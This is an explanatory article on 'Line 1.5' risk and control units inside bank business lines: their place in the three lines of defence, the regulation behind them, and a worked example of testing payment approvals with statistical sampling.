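# "Line 1.5": risk and control staff inside business units, in banks and AI companies

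## The three lines of defence and the unit in between

"Line 1.5" is bankers' shorthand for a team of risk and control specialists that works inside a business unit and answers to that unit's managers. The number refers to the three lines of defence, the model most banks use to divide up risk work. The people who take a risk form the first line, the people who oversee them form the second, and internal auditors form the third. A control team inside the business shares features with the first two lines, so bankers place it halfway between them. Comparable arrangements exist outside banking. AI companies, for instance, employ safety researchers to assess models their own employer hopes to release.

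### A payments business and its three lines

A bank's payments business moves money for companies and households. One risk is that a large sum goes to the wrong account, through a typing mistake or fraud, and is never recovered. To reduce that risk, the business uses a control, a step that prevents or detects a failure, such as requiring a second employee to approve any payment above £1 million. The head of payments is the risk owner, so she is accountable for the misdirected payment and for the approval step. She and the staff who enter and release payments belong to the first line.

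The bank's risk function is the second line. Its staff report to a chief risk officer, who does not work for the head of payments. They write the bank-wide rule that large payments need two approvals, track recorded errors, and may ask why the threshold is £1 million when most losses come from payments of £300,000. Their questioning counts as challenge if they have enough authority to make the head of payments lower the threshold, or to hold back a new product until she does. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board. The auditors check everyone else's work, including whether the second approvals took place and whether the risk function noticed when they did not.

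*Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (Daisley, McGuire and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, explains this division by starting from the principle that people who benefit from a risk should be accountable for it. But risk-takers tend to be optimistic and think short-term, and they often gain more from success than they lose from failure, so a bank also needs somebody independent to set boundaries. The board then needs assurance that the exchange between risk-takers and overseers works.

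Banks used the model before anyone codified it. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history by a risk-software vendor, cites a 2003 paper in which Britain's Financial Services Authority observed that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, published a version in 2013. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, referred to the three lines in its 2015 governance principles. The Institute dropped the word "defence" from its version in 2020, but many bankers and some regulators still use it.

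### The business control unit and its neighbours

The payments business could also have a team of ten whose manager reports to the head of payments. Each month they sample large payments and check that a second person with the right authority approved each one, which is an example of control testing. They log the failures and press their colleagues to fix them. Nobody on the team sells payment services or releases payments.

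This team is a business control unit. It sits in the business and reports to business management, and its staff specialise in risk and control and do not earn revenue. A team must have all of these features to count as a business control unit. The employee who gives the second approval also sits in the business and reports to its management, but she operates the control as part of daily payment processing. A central testing team might draw the same sample of payments, but it works outside the business and has no particular loyalty to it.

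Pike (2020), in *An oversight framework to keep senior executives in control*, defines the 1.5 line in much the same way, as a function that reports to the business and concentrates on risk, compliance and control. He compares it to manufacturers moving quality inspectors from the end of the production line into each stage of the process. In his view, second-line staff who get that close to the business tend to lose their ability to give assurance about it. Pike founded a company that sells oversight software, so he has a commercial reason to favour these units, but his definition does not depend on his support for them.

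Business control units and embedded second-line staff are easy to confuse because they can work side by side, but they report to different managers. A compliance officer may sit next to the control tester, go to the same morning meeting and know the payments system equally well, but the compliance function sets her objectives and pay and decides on her promotion. If she thinks the approval threshold is too high and the head of payments disagrees, she can take the matter to a boss who works elsewhere in the bank. The tester reports to the head of payments or to somebody who works for the head of payments.

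These arrangements are hard to tell apart by job title. Banks that split their first line often call the risk owners "1A" and the control specialists "1B". 1LOD, which organises events for first-line control staff, invites people from the "Chief Controls Office", the "Business Control Unit", "Business Risk Management" and "Business Assurance", among others. Oliver Wyman recently called the control teams inside business operations "first-line risk management", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Banks Adapting to Digital Transformation By Overhauling Risk Management* (2026).

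The same title can even belong to different lines. The panel for Acin's *Risk Control 2022*, a webinar on controls in the first line, included a chief controls officer from Barclays and Morgan Stanley's global head of "BU [business unit] risk management". So at Morgan Stanley, business unit risk management was apparently first-line work. Yet one of the worrying remarks that Daisley and colleagues list in their paper is, "If the Business Unit Risk team are 2nd line, what line is Group Risk?" That speaker's business unit risk team had been put in the second line, which left the speaker unsure what the central risk function was for. To tell which line a "business risk" or "control" office belongs to, one has to find out whom its head reports to.

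### By department or by activity

Part of the confusion comes from the fact that banks have two ways of assigning a person to a line.

A bank can separate the first line from the second by department or by activity. If it divides them by department, everybody in the payments business is first line and everybody under the chief risk officer is second line. If it divides them by activity, releasing a payment or running the approval step is first-line work wherever the person sits, and monitoring or questioning somebody else's handling of a risk is second-line work.

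For most employees the two methods give the same answer. *The three lines of defence: a health warning*, a Risk.net editorial, says that everyone knows where to put a bond trader, an operational risk manager or an internal auditor, but that information security teams and the specialist risk managers who sit with individual business lines are harder to place.

The ten people in payments are a case of this kind. They are in the first line by department, because their manager reports to the head of payments. But much of their work looks like second-line work, because they monitor, advise and sometimes challenge. Staff are called "Line 1.5" when a bank declines to choose between these two classifications.

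Sorting by activity is also difficult because risk professionals disagree about which activities belong to which line. For example, RMA (2020), a survey report by the Risk Management Association, an American professional body for financial risk staff, describes control testing as normally the job of the risk owner in the first line, while the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 position paper lists testing among possible second-line tasks. Practice varies too. In an October 2025 survey by ProSight (2025), one respondent reported that the second line still performed most control validation and hoped that a new testing framework would strengthen the first line's ownership of it. The monthly sample of large payments could therefore be first-line work at one bank and second-line work at another. A single employee might also spend the morning helping to redesign the approval step, which is clearly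 work for the business, and the afternoon testing whether it functions.

According to Risk.net's *The three lines of defence: a Sisyphean labour?*, many banks have responded by revising their frameworks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander. Some have added intermediate lines of control, and some assign staff by activity. Daisley and colleagues recommend mapping roles process by process, starting with the risk and then asking which team does what. For misdirected payments, a bank would record who sets the threshold, who gives the second approval, who tests the approvals and who can overrule the head of payments. This takes longer than labelling teams on an organisation chart, but it is more likely to reveal a task that nobody owns.

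The same consultants are suspicious of anything between the first and second lines. Their signs that a firm has adopted the model in name only include the statement "We play more of a line 1 B role here" and giving first- and second-line roles to one team or person.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) takes a more relaxed view, writing in its 2020 paper that first- and second-line roles "may be blended or separated". It says the lines distinguish roles and are not meant as structures, and that a team or even an individual may hold both kinds of role. *New lines*, from its British affiliate, the Chartered IIA, goes a little further and welcomes a move away from arguing over whether people "cross" or "blur" the line, because those arguments have too often reinforced silos.

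Most of the apparent contradiction with the consultants comes from a difference in audience. The IIA writes for organisations of every kind, including small ones where a single manager has to do both jobs. It also acknowledges that some organisations, especially regulated financial institutions, are required by law to secure the second line's independence through its reporting lines. A bank therefore cannot use the 2020 paper to justify calling its payments control team "blended" and doing without a separate risk function. But the IIA also holds that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, so a compliance officer is more independent than the control tester at the next desk only by degree.

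The IIA has since replaced that paper with a version dated 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026). Protecht finds no material change from 2020. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, also reports that the core structure remains, and adds that second-line functions support the first line while keeping "sufficient organizational separation" to spot patterns and emerging risks. If that summary is accurate, a team that works for the head of payments would struggle to qualify as second line, however much monitoring it does.

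### How institutions sort their own departments

The best available figures on where institutions draw these boundaries date from May and June 2020, when RMA collected 135 survey responses, 68% of them from institutions with less than $60 billion in assets. About 80% of institutions had adopted the three lines. RMA then asked which of the lines particular departments belonged to.

| Department | First line | Second line | Third line or other |
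|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Finance | 67% | 24% | 8% |
| Information security | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| Data governance | 44% | 47% | 10% |
| Legal | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| Regulatory affairs | 16% | 65% | 19% |
| Compliance | 11% | 80% | 9% |

Fifteen of the 135 institutions placed even compliance in the first line, though most textbook diagrams put it in the second. Respondents split almost evenly on information security, probably because such a department both operates controls, such as firewalls and passwords, and sets standards for other departments and checks whether they comply. A questionnaire that allows only one line per department forces respondents to choose whichever kind of work seems more important. Some respondents evidently thought the first line was the wrong place for information security, because their examples of second-line duties sitting in the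 first line included a chief information security officer who reported there. They also described much other work on the wrong side of the boundary, which matters for the problem of duplication.

RMA did not ask about business control units, so its survey shows that the boundary is unsettled but not how many teams work across it. Most of the answers came from smaller institutions, which presumably have less need of a separate control team in every business. Only 27 came from institutions with $250 billion or more.

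Newer surveys exist, but none repeats RMA's question. The closest on information security is a 2025 Risk.net survey of 39 major banks, *In more than 90% of banks, second line tackles cyber risk*. Its figure is not evidence of a rise from RMA's 44%, because its banks are larger and a second line can "tackle" cyber risk while the first line does so too. IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, which surveyed over 3,000 respondents between September and November 2025, finds that 72% of organisations use the model to define second- and third-line roles. But it covers the boundary between risk functions and auditors, whereas the business control unit sits between the first and second lines. The boundary with audit is evidently not strict either, since 32% of respondents said their head of internal audit had some second-line duties.

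The most recent evidence on the first line is opinion. Teneo, a consultancy, surveyed 40 chief risk officers in the last quarter of 2025 for its *UK Financial Services Chief Risk Officer Survey 2026* (2026). Their firms still had the three lines in place, but the officers were less confident that the first line really owned its risks or that challenge was effective.

Both doubts apply to the ten people in payments. If they sample large payments in March, the risk function samples them in May and the auditors check them again in September, the bank has to ask whether the unit adds anything. The harder question is whether the unit can object to its own managers and be listened to. If its sample shows that the second approver has been clicking "yes" without looking, fixing the problem would slow payments down. The tester would have to persuade the head of payments, who has targets to meet and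 a say in the tester's pay.

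## Why banks put control staff inside business units

The three lines of defence predate the 2008 financial crisis, but supervisors in several countries spelled out the first line's duties only after the crisis. Traders and product managers had little time or training for these duties, so banks hired or transferred specialists to carry them out inside the business. Fines and critical audit reports then gave the specialists more to do.

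### New duties for the first line

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee issued principles for managing it in 2003 and updated them in 2011 to reflect lessons from the financial crisis, according to its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). Risk.net's feature *The three lines of defence* explains that the update recommended that model partly so that supervisors could see more easily who in each business owned a risk.

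A 2014 review found that banks had not adequately implemented several of the Basel Committee's principles for managing operational risk, according to *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023), a summary from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), which supports bank supervisors. *Three lines of defence* (Turner, 2022), a journal article by a compliance consultant, quotes the same review's finding that banks had "inappropriately classified responsibilities" across the lines. The Committee revised the principles again in 2021 and still lists that version as current.

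American rules were more detailed. In 2010, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began telling large banks informally that it expected better risk management. It turned those expectations into written standards in 2014, according to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2025). The standards covered banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and those with $750 billion or more had to comply by 10 November 2014, two months after they were published.

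The OCC (2023) calls the first line the "front line unit". To qualify, a unit must be accountable for at least one of eight kinds of risk, such as credit, operational or compliance risk. It must also do one of the following:

- earn revenue or reduce expenses;
- provide operational support for delivering products or services to customers;
- provide technology to other units that the standards cover.

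In a payments business, the first item covers the people who sell payment services, the second the staff who release payments, and the third the engineers who maintain the system. Lawyers are normally exempt, but the first line is still very large. Balbir Bakhshi, then head of non-financial risk management at Deutsche Bank, made the point in *The three lines of defence* that most of a bank's employees are in the first line once it includes the IT and operations staff who serve the revenue earners.

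Under the standards, each front line unit should keep assessing its material risks, write policies that include limits on those risks, and follow both its own procedures and the risk function's. It should also employ enough people with the right skills to do this. The unit can do the work alone or with "another organizational unit that has the purpose of assisting a front line unit".

That phrase is the closest the OCC standards come to describing line 1.5. It allows, but does not require, a bank to give the head of payments a control team. The standards also bar front-line executives from overseeing an independent risk management unit, so a team that reports to the head of payments cannot count as the second line.

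British regulators put more weight on individuals. In 2014 Clive Adamson, then director of supervision at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, said responsibility for conduct should be "firmly rooted in the first line", as Turner reports. The Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016, made named executives personally answerable for their areas. Regulators interview candidates for influential posts before firms appoint them, and each executive has a detailed job description. A regulator can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area.

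An executive responsible for payments therefore has a personal reason to want records of what she did to prevent misdirected payments. In a large bank, she would need help keeping them. Deloitte's undated summary, *Mission*, lists the regime among the pressures that led large institutions to appoint executives in charge of controls. The other pressures it mentions include cost, old and complicated systems, and checks done by too many separate teams.

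### Why the work could not stay where it was

These rules made the first line responsible for assessing risks and looking after controls, but did not give traders the ability or time to do so. A senior operational risk manager at a UK bank asked in *The three lines of defence* whether people paid to earn revenue had "the skills and appetite to look beyond their specialism". Edward Sankey, a consultant and former chair of the Institute of Operational Risk, observed that first-line managers often think compliance work demotivates their staff, and so are inclined to let the second line do what their staff leave undone.

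A second line that does the control work a business unit has left undone ends up having to check its own work. Suppose the central risk team writes the payments unit's risk assessment and tests the second approvals. The OCC standards expect that team to tell the chief executive and the board about significant cases where its view of a risk differs from the front line unit's. Here the only view is the risk team's, so there is no difference to report. If the approval tests are badly designed, the risk team would have to object to its own design.

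Some banks responded by moving the staff along with the work. Turner writes that banks have transferred second-line employees into the first line to help put controls in place and check whether they work. She thinks this can persuade business units to take the risk framework seriously. But she warns that business managers may hand over responsibility for the risk, and that relations with the risk function may become too "pally".

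Turner notes that a bank can instead keep the reviewers in the second line and divide that line in two, with one part reviewing controls and the other responsible for policy. This also separates those who write the rules from those who check the controls, but it leaves the business without its own specialists. Not every institution has finished moving the work, as the ProSight respondent's remark about control validation shows.

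Banks also put control staff inside business units to improve communication between the first and second lines. In *The three lines of defence*, senior risk managers admitted that some second-line teams had too few people who had ever worked on a risk-taking desk, and that the first line sometimes accused the second of speaking a different language. *Anticipating change*, a webinar report that IBM paid Risk.net to publish, also traces the "1b line" to communication problems. Panellist Kevin Krueger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's markets group, said a first-line control unit should explain why the second line wants certain information and help obtain it. For example, if the risk function asks the payments business for a list of every approval that failed last year, somebody has to know both where the data is and what the risk function means by "failed".

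### Fines, findings and repairs

Failures added to the workload. By the time *The three lines of defence* was published, the world's biggest banks had paid $320 billion in fines since the crisis. From 2011 to 2016, 88 banks reported 347,498 loss events to an industry database, or roughly 650 per bank per year. Gross losses came to more than €200 billion, which includes some of the same fines. Most of these events cannot have been scandals, but a bank that wants to avoid a repeat has to find out what went wrong and change something, usually in the business.

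Supervisors sometimes ordered banks to fix their risk management. In 2020 the OCC fined Citigroup $400 million and criticised its failure to establish effective front-line units, among other weaknesses. Turner reports that the accompanying order required the bank to document who was responsible for risk management in each front-line unit, along with corresponding procedures. Citigroup pledged to spend $1 billion over several years on its risk and control systems.

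Although the requirements that Turner describes do not include a separate control unit, a bank probably could not have met them without one or something similar. A central team can design a template for recording responsibilities, but people who know each business are needed to fill in thousands of copies correctly and keep them up to date.

Internal audit created demand for these staff in a different way. According to Turner, the Senior Managers Regime and changes to pay led senior managers to prioritize clean audit reports, and firms often judge managers on the number of findings in a report rather than on how well they manage risk overall. A manager judged this way has good reason to want her own testers, who can find a failed approval in March and fix it before the auditors arrive in September. This may well reduce the risk, but the testers will tend to spend their time on whatever the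 auditors are likely to look at, including problems that matter little.

### The chief control officer

As banks added first-line control staff, they created the post of chief control officer (or "chief controls officer") to lead them within a division or across the whole company. The officer may report to a chief operating officer or to the head of a business. Deloitte, which sells advice to large institutions, says "an increasing number" of them have created the post in response to the pressures on chief operating officers, but it gives no adoption rate.

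HSBC is the clearest example of a bank fitting control specialists into the three lines. According to *The three lines of defence*, the bank decided to assign responsibilities by the process each person oversees and defined five roles. The first line has risk owners, control owners, and business risk control managers, who help with risk and control assessments. The second line has risk stewards, who sit in the risk function, and operational risk officers, who set the overall policy. In the payments example, the head of payments would be a risk owner and her ten control specialists would be business risk control managers.

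HSBC has also had chief control officers, including Anna Hardwick, who held the post for global operations when she spoke on the panel in *Anticipating change*. She saw the 1b line as a way to concentrate expertise and make sure somebody completes the key checks. She also said there was always a risk of "a drain of accountability from the first line", which a bank could avoid by being clear about who answered for what.

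There is less evidence about the other banks. Deutsche Bank's review paid particular attention to individual roles, but *The three lines of defence* mentions no control office there and does not describe what Santander changed. Barclays had a chief controls officer by 2022, when one spoke on Acin's panel. Several large banks rearranged their first lines after the crisis, and at least two appointed executives to run controls in them, but this does not show that the post became standard.

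Banks seldom publish headcounts for these teams. One of the few figures comes from TIAA, an American pension and investment company. In Deloitte's interview *The Emergence of Chief Controls Officers* (copyright 2022), Pamela Feldstein describes a 60-person controls team she had started building at the beginning of the year. She reported to the chief operating officer.

TIAA already had risk and control professionals scattered across its businesses, and most of Feldstein's 60 recruits came from inside the company, so the jobs were not all new. The internal recruits had backgrounds in operations, audit, testing and risk management. Some of the 60 worked on company-wide repair programmes. TIAA also replaced specialists embedded in separate businesses, the arrangement that "line 1.5" usually describes, with a central first-line team that kept contacts in each business. The figure therefore gives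 a rough size for a first-line controls office, but multiplying it by the number of business units in a bank would be a mistake.

Adoption across the industry is harder still to estimate, since RMA's survey did not cover control units. Growth in specialist staff is better documented in the second line. *The three lines of defence* reports that the largest US banks estimated a tenfold increase in their model validators, who check the mathematical models a bank relies on, after supervisors issued guidance in 2011. This shows how strongly banks can respond to supervisory guidance, but not that they hired first-line control staff at a similar rate.

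### Built for the business or for the examiners

Supporters of business control units say the units keep responsibility for risk in the business, supply expertise that revenue earners lack, and let the business act faster because it does not have to wait for a distant department. A less flattering explanation is that banks created them to satisfy examiners, the officials who inspect banks for the supervisor. A senior risk manager at a US bank, quoted in *The three lines of defence*, said that "regulators forced the pace here" and that no group of chief executives had decided they needed the model. Banks set up many of the structures in a hurry.

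The timing gives this explanation some support. British firms adopted the three lines without being told to, but the control units appear to have come later, with the rules. *How to upgrade your first line of defence*, the notice for the IBM-sponsored webinar, suggested that front-office control functions might still be "in their infancy" and tied their importance to recent guidance from the Federal Reserve and the FCA. Feldstein, too, said the trend started with regulators asking questions. She also gave another reason, that TIAA's new chief executive wanted controls to keep pace with the company's strategy.

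Pressure from supervisors can explain why banks acted, but not why they chose to put control staff inside business units. Neither the OCC's definition of a front line unit nor its list of duties requires a separate team. A bank could instead have trained its traders, or given each head of business fewer targets and more time for controls. The need for expertise explains the choice better than other explanations do, because testing a sample of payments properly takes skills that a salesperson has no other reason to learn. A model that began as a response to examiners can also still turn out to be useful. The same US manager who said regulators had forced the pace thought the model had matured a lot, and was about 80% of the way to where it should be, compared with 30% three or four years earlier.

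The evidence for speed is weaker. Feldstein argues that a controls team helps a company launch products because somebody looks at the new risks early and checks that the controls develop along with the product. This is plausible, but Feldstein heads such a team and does not compare launches with and without one. The claim about ownership is the most doubtful of the three. Hardwick and Turner both worry that a control team may make managers feel less responsible, and Christophe Delaure of IBM suggested in *Anticipating change* that a 1b line can be a sign that the first line lacks confidence or that its work has become too complex for it. A head of payments who calls the approval failures "the control team's problem" takes less responsibility for them than she would without the team.

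The United States may soon provide a better test. In December 2025 the OCC proposed in the Federal Register to raise the threshold for its standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. This would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, or from 31 banking groups to five if affiliated banks are counted together. The OCC now describes its standards as extremely prescriptive and thinks only the largest banks may justify the burden. It asked whether to refine the definition of a front line unit, give banks more freedom in assigning roles, or rescind the standards. Comments closed on 2 March 2026. The OCC's list of rules for the year included no final version by early September, so the $50 billion threshold still applied (OCC, 2026).

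On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced that examiners and banks should prioritize material financial risks and substantive violations of law over "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". A joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, takes effect on 2 November 2026. It makes it harder for examiners to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that obliges the bank to fix a problem and report to its board. According to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a legal briefing, a weakness not serious enough to meet the new standard will lead only to informal feedback, and the bank will not need an action plan. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

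If banks built control units mainly for examiners, the 30 banks that the OCC proposes to release should start to shrink them once the rules change. Most of the units should survive if the banks find them useful. The result will be hard to interpret, though, because the Federal Reserve has its own risk-management rules for large banking groups, and because a bank may cut a useful team to save money.

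Banks would also still have legal reasons to do some of the testing. According to Mondaq, examiners can still issue a matter requiring attention for any violation of banking law, however small the financial harm, and a violation can lead to a fine. A bank looking for savings would therefore take less legal risk by cutting paperwork about minor processes than by cutting the tests that show whether its payments business obeys the law.

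## What a business control unit does, step by step

The staff of a business control unit map how a process works, help managers rate its risks, test its controls, record what goes wrong, follow the repairs, and prepare answers for anyone who checks the business. Not every unit does all six. Protiviti's *Agile Risk Management*, an undated article about the consultancy's survey of these teams, reports that 57% of them document and track risks, controls and issues, and that 43% test controls. Banks differ on the details, but a sensible division of the work looks like this:

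| Step | What comes in | Who should decide | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Procedures, system records, interviews with staff | The risk owner confirms that the map is accurate | A list of steps, risks and controls |
| Self-assessment | The map, past losses, test and audit results | The risk owner sets the ratings | Ratings and a list of weak controls |
| Control testing | A full list of transactions and a definition of failure | The control unit picks the sample and judges each case | Exceptions and their likely cause |
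| Losses and near misses | Staff reports and accounting entries | The control unit classifies each event under bank-wide rules | A record of the event and its cause |
| Repairs | Findings from tests, events and audits | The risk owner chooses the repair; the control unit tests it | A working repair, or a recorded decision to accept the risk |
| Answers to reviewers | Questions from the second line, auditors and supervisors | The risk owner approves the answer | An explanation with evidence |

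The best evidence on where these steps fail comes from the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), which also found misclassified responsibilities across the three lines. Sixty systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions answered 180 questions about their own practices. Nobody visited the banks to check the answers, so actual practices may have been worse than reported, and many banks have presumably changed their systems since.

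The example that runs through the steps is invented, and uses the same payments business and £1 million approval threshold as before.

### Mapping the process

The payments unit starts by writing down how a large payment gets from request to release. A clerk enters it, a supervisor checks the account number, a second person with the right authority approves it, and the system sends it. The unit notes beside each step what could go wrong and which control should prevent or catch it. The head of payments then confirms that the written steps match what her staff do.

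Pike recommends a longer map that starts with regulations and runs through policies, procedures, risks and controls to the tests. When a test fails, a manager can then see which legal duty is in doubt. One control may serve several rules, and one rule may need several controls, so there are soon too many links for a spreadsheet. He reports that a large US firm took five years to build such a map worldwide, and he advises banks to record as few details as possible about each item.

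The amount of work discourages banks from mapping their processes. Process mapping was one of the least used tools in the Basel Committee's review. Many banks used it only for financial reporting, and some doubted that they would learn more from it than from the tools they already had. Others mapped only their most important and riskiest processes, which seems a reasonable compromise.

A finished map can also be wrong. Suppose the payments unit copied its map from the procedures manual, which does not mention that clerks can amend a payment after entering it. The system checks the amount against the £1 million threshold only at entry, so if a clerk enters £900,000 and later corrects it to £1.2 million, the payment goes out without a second approval. Someone who watched the clerks for a morning might have noticed this.

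### Rating the risks

In the risk and control self-assessment, the head of payments usually rates each risk as it would be without controls (the inherent risk), judges how well the controls work, and then rates the risk that remains (the residual risk). She rates the inherent risk of misdirected payments as high, but she believes the second approval works, so she rates the residual risk as low. The control unit organises the exercise, brings the loss records and test results, and points out ratings that do not fit this evidence. One bank in the Basel Committee's review also sorted each residual risk into one of four categories: treat, tolerate, terminate or transfer.

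Fewer than half of the 60 banks had introduced the self-assessment throughout the bank. Some built it up from individual business units, others started at the top, and some did it only when a business changed something. Only a few reviewed their riskier businesses more often than the rest. These differences make it hard to compare a "low" rating in payments with a "low" rating in trading.

McKinsey, the consultancy, describes one attempt to solve this in an undated account of its work for a top ten global bank. The bank merged the separate assessments done by compliance, operational risk and other second-line teams into one, and could then compare controls across about 100 trading units. McKinsey says this made subjective ratings more objective, but does not say whether losses fell.

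Even with an agreed common method, people still rate controls that they run themselves. A speaker quoted in 1LoD's *1st Line Risk & Control Deep Dive* (2025), an event report, doubted that anyone who worked with a control every day could be objective about its design. In 1LoD's *1st line Risk & Control Forecast 2022*, an executive from a control office said the self-assessment had failed to spot the industry's problems with surveillance, record-keeping and money laundering.

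The second line should challenge the self-assessment by asking what evidence supports each rating. The evidence for the second approval's rating is last year's rating and a map that leaves out amended payments.

### Testing the second approvals

In March the payments business releases 2,000 payments above £1 million. The control unit samples 60 of them and finds 3 without a valid second approval, a 5% exception rate.

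Before drawing the sample, the tester had to define the population, the full set of payments she wanted to draw conclusions about. She chose every payment whose final amount was above £1 million. If she had used the amount at entry, she would have excluded payments that rose above £1 million later, and might have found nothing wrong.

How far the tester can generalise from the 3 failures depends on how she picked the 60 payments. OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners, distinguishes random samples from "judgmental" ones, in which the examiner picks items that look risky. A judgmental sample can uncover specific failures, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. If the tester had picked the payments that looked most suspicious, she could report only that 3 of those 60 failed, and could not estimate how many of the other 1,940 did.

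Because she picked the payments at random, she can use her sample to estimate how many of March's 2,000 payments lacked approval. The 5% rate in the sample suggests about 100, but the true number could be nearly 250. For a random sample of 59 items with 3 exceptions, the OCC's tables give an upper bound of 12.62% at 95% confidence, and for her sample of 60 the bound is about 12.4%.

The number 59 is the smallest sample that, if every payment passes, rules out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence. If 5% of all payments were faulty, a randomly chosen payment would pass with probability 0.95, and *n* payments would all pass with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. That probability first drops below 5% when *n* reaches 59. The general formula is *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), where *C* is the confidence level and *p* is the failure rate to be ruled out. To rule out a rate of 1% with the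 same confidence, the tester would need 299 payments with no exceptions. So even a perfect result from her 60 payments would not have shown that the second approval always took place.

The cause of the failures matters more than the exact rate. The OCC tells examiners to check whether exceptions have something in common, and here all three payments rose above the threshold only when they were amended. The tester therefore asks for every such payment in March. There were 90, and none had a second approval. Those 90 failures are 4.5% of the month's large payments, close to the sample's estimate, and the bank now knows it needs to fix the approval step for payments that an amendment takes above the threshold.

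Only half of the banks in the Basel Committee's review said they had fully implemented a formal process for verifying management's controls. Testing takes a lot of people. Protiviti says control functions at some large institutions grew from a couple of hundred full-time employees to several thousand, and much of the growth it saw came from the need for testers.

### Losses and near misses

The bank had an earlier chance to find the gap. In January a clerk amended a payment to £1.4 million and mistyped the account number. The company that received the money returned it the next day, so the bank lost nothing.

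Most banks in the Basel Committee's review had a well-established process for recording losses, although some ignored those below a threshold such as $10,000. Only a few also collected and analysed near misses. At a bank that records only losses, the control unit would never hear about the January payment, and the gap would remain until somebody tested the approvals.

Records can also be incomplete. Many banks compared their recorded losses with the accounts every month, but this cannot reveal near misses, which leave no loss in the accounts. Banks also commonly asked managers to confirm that they had reported every event they knew about, a check that depends on the managers' honesty and on whether anyone had told them about the events.

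A few banks did better. They required the business to investigate the root cause of any event above a set size, such as $100,000, including near misses, and the second line then reviewed the investigation. One bank used its loss records to look for overly generous self-assessments. Either practice could have exposed the amendment gap in January, and checking the loss records would have cast doubt on the head of payments' low rating.

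### From finding to closure

The control unit proposes to rate the March finding "high" because 90 payments worth more than £90 million went out without the control. The head of payments prefers "medium" because the bank has lost no money. A good rating scale would count what could have happened as well as what did. The second line should challenge the rating at this point, particularly if the unit lowers it after talking to the head of payments, who influences the pay of the unit's staff.

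The unit then assigns the finding to the head of payments as risk owner. Engineers will have to change the software, but she decides how much time they spend on it and whether to slow down payments in the meantime. If the unit assigned the finding to the engineers, they would be responsible for a risk they cannot accept or refuse on the bank's behalf.

The Institute of Operational Risk advises weighing costs against benefits when planning repairs, and monitoring progress afterwards. The head of payments chooses a quick repair and a lasting one. From April, a supervisor will check a list of amended payments every evening. By June, engineers will change the software so that a payment goes back for approval if an amendment takes it above £1 million.

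The evening check could become permanent, which would be a problem because it detects errors only after the money has gone and depends on someone reading a list carefully every day. Speakers at the 2025 1LoD event complained that banks too often respond to a failed control by adding a manual check and leaving that check in place. One thought control officers should stop such checks from accumulating. Many banks in the Basel review had not fully implemented a process for creating, monitoring and completing action plans. The second line should therefore challenge the June deadline, ask whether the evening check is good enough until then, and question any request for an extension.

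The new software goes live on time, and the unit retests in July. It checks all 85 payments that crossed the threshold through an amendment that month, because another random sample of 60 large payments would include only about three of them, too few to test the fix properly. All 85 have a second approval. The unit also takes a random sample of the other large payments, in case the new software has broken something that used to work.

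The unit can now recommend closing the finding, and the head of payments updates her map and self-assessment. Before agreeing to close it, the second line should pick some of the July payments itself and check them. It should also ask about the months before March, when anyone who knew of the gap could have used it to steal. The OCC tells examiners to consider asking for a review of past cases when customers may have been harmed or the bank may face significant risk.

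Some banks told the Basel Committee that they had significant difficulty applying this kind of challenge consistently and showing that it had happened. At some banks, the central risk team took part in reviews of new products only as a member of the approval committee. The Basel Committee thought this might not give the team enough opportunity to challenge the business. A risk officer who first hears about the amendment gap at the meeting that closes the finding would have the same problem.

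### Answering the second line, auditors and supervisors

In September, the auditors ask how the business knows its second approvals work. To answer, the control unit gathers the March sample, the list of 90 payments, the record of the software change and the July results. The head of payments approves the answer because it describes her business and she will have to defend it.

Pike says auditors and regulators now tend to assume that a process without evidence did not happen. In his view, a bank that can show it found a problem and has a plan to fix it is in a much better position than one that cannot. He also warns against vague indicators and against combining daily, weekly and annual data in one monthly statement. For example, if the head of payments confirms every month that "approvals are effective", somebody needs to know whether the latest test was last week or last year.

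Collecting evidence can also take time away from the work that the evidence is supposed to document. A participant at 1LoD's 2022 event said that repair programmes forced control teams to spend their time on evidence "instead of closing the gaps in the control environment".

Good answers can change what the reviewers do. In *Enhancing risk management*, a webinar for the accountancy body ICAEW, Haddon and Harper (2025) suggest that an effective line 1.5 lets the second line do fewer detailed tests and spend more time judging the quality of the unit's work and comparing the results with other risk data. Auditors, in turn, can spend less time looking for the causes of serious weaknesses. But this works only if the manager understands the answers she approves and the reviewers know how independent the tests were.

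### When the unit takes over the manager's job

Suppose the head of payments is busy, so a specialist in the control unit draws the map, proposes the ratings, writes the repair plan and drafts the reply to the auditors. The head of payments signs all four documents. They may well be better than what she would have written, but when the chief risk officer asks why she thinks the residual risk is low, she can't answer without calling the specialist.

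Haddon and Harper worry about accountability, as Hardwick and Turner do, and add that risk owners may come to know less about the bank's core policies and procedures. Protiviti expects control functions to start leading repairs and advising on important business decisions, which would give managers more opportunity to step back.

Specialists can write the documents, as long as the manager makes the decisions. The OCC's standards allow this, and few heads of payments know how to design a random sample. The second line could check who is deciding by asking the manager, without the specialist in the room, how a payment might escape approval and what she postponed to pay for the software change. It could also compare the unit's drafts with the final versions. If she hasn't changed any ratings in two years, she probably isn't reading the drafts.

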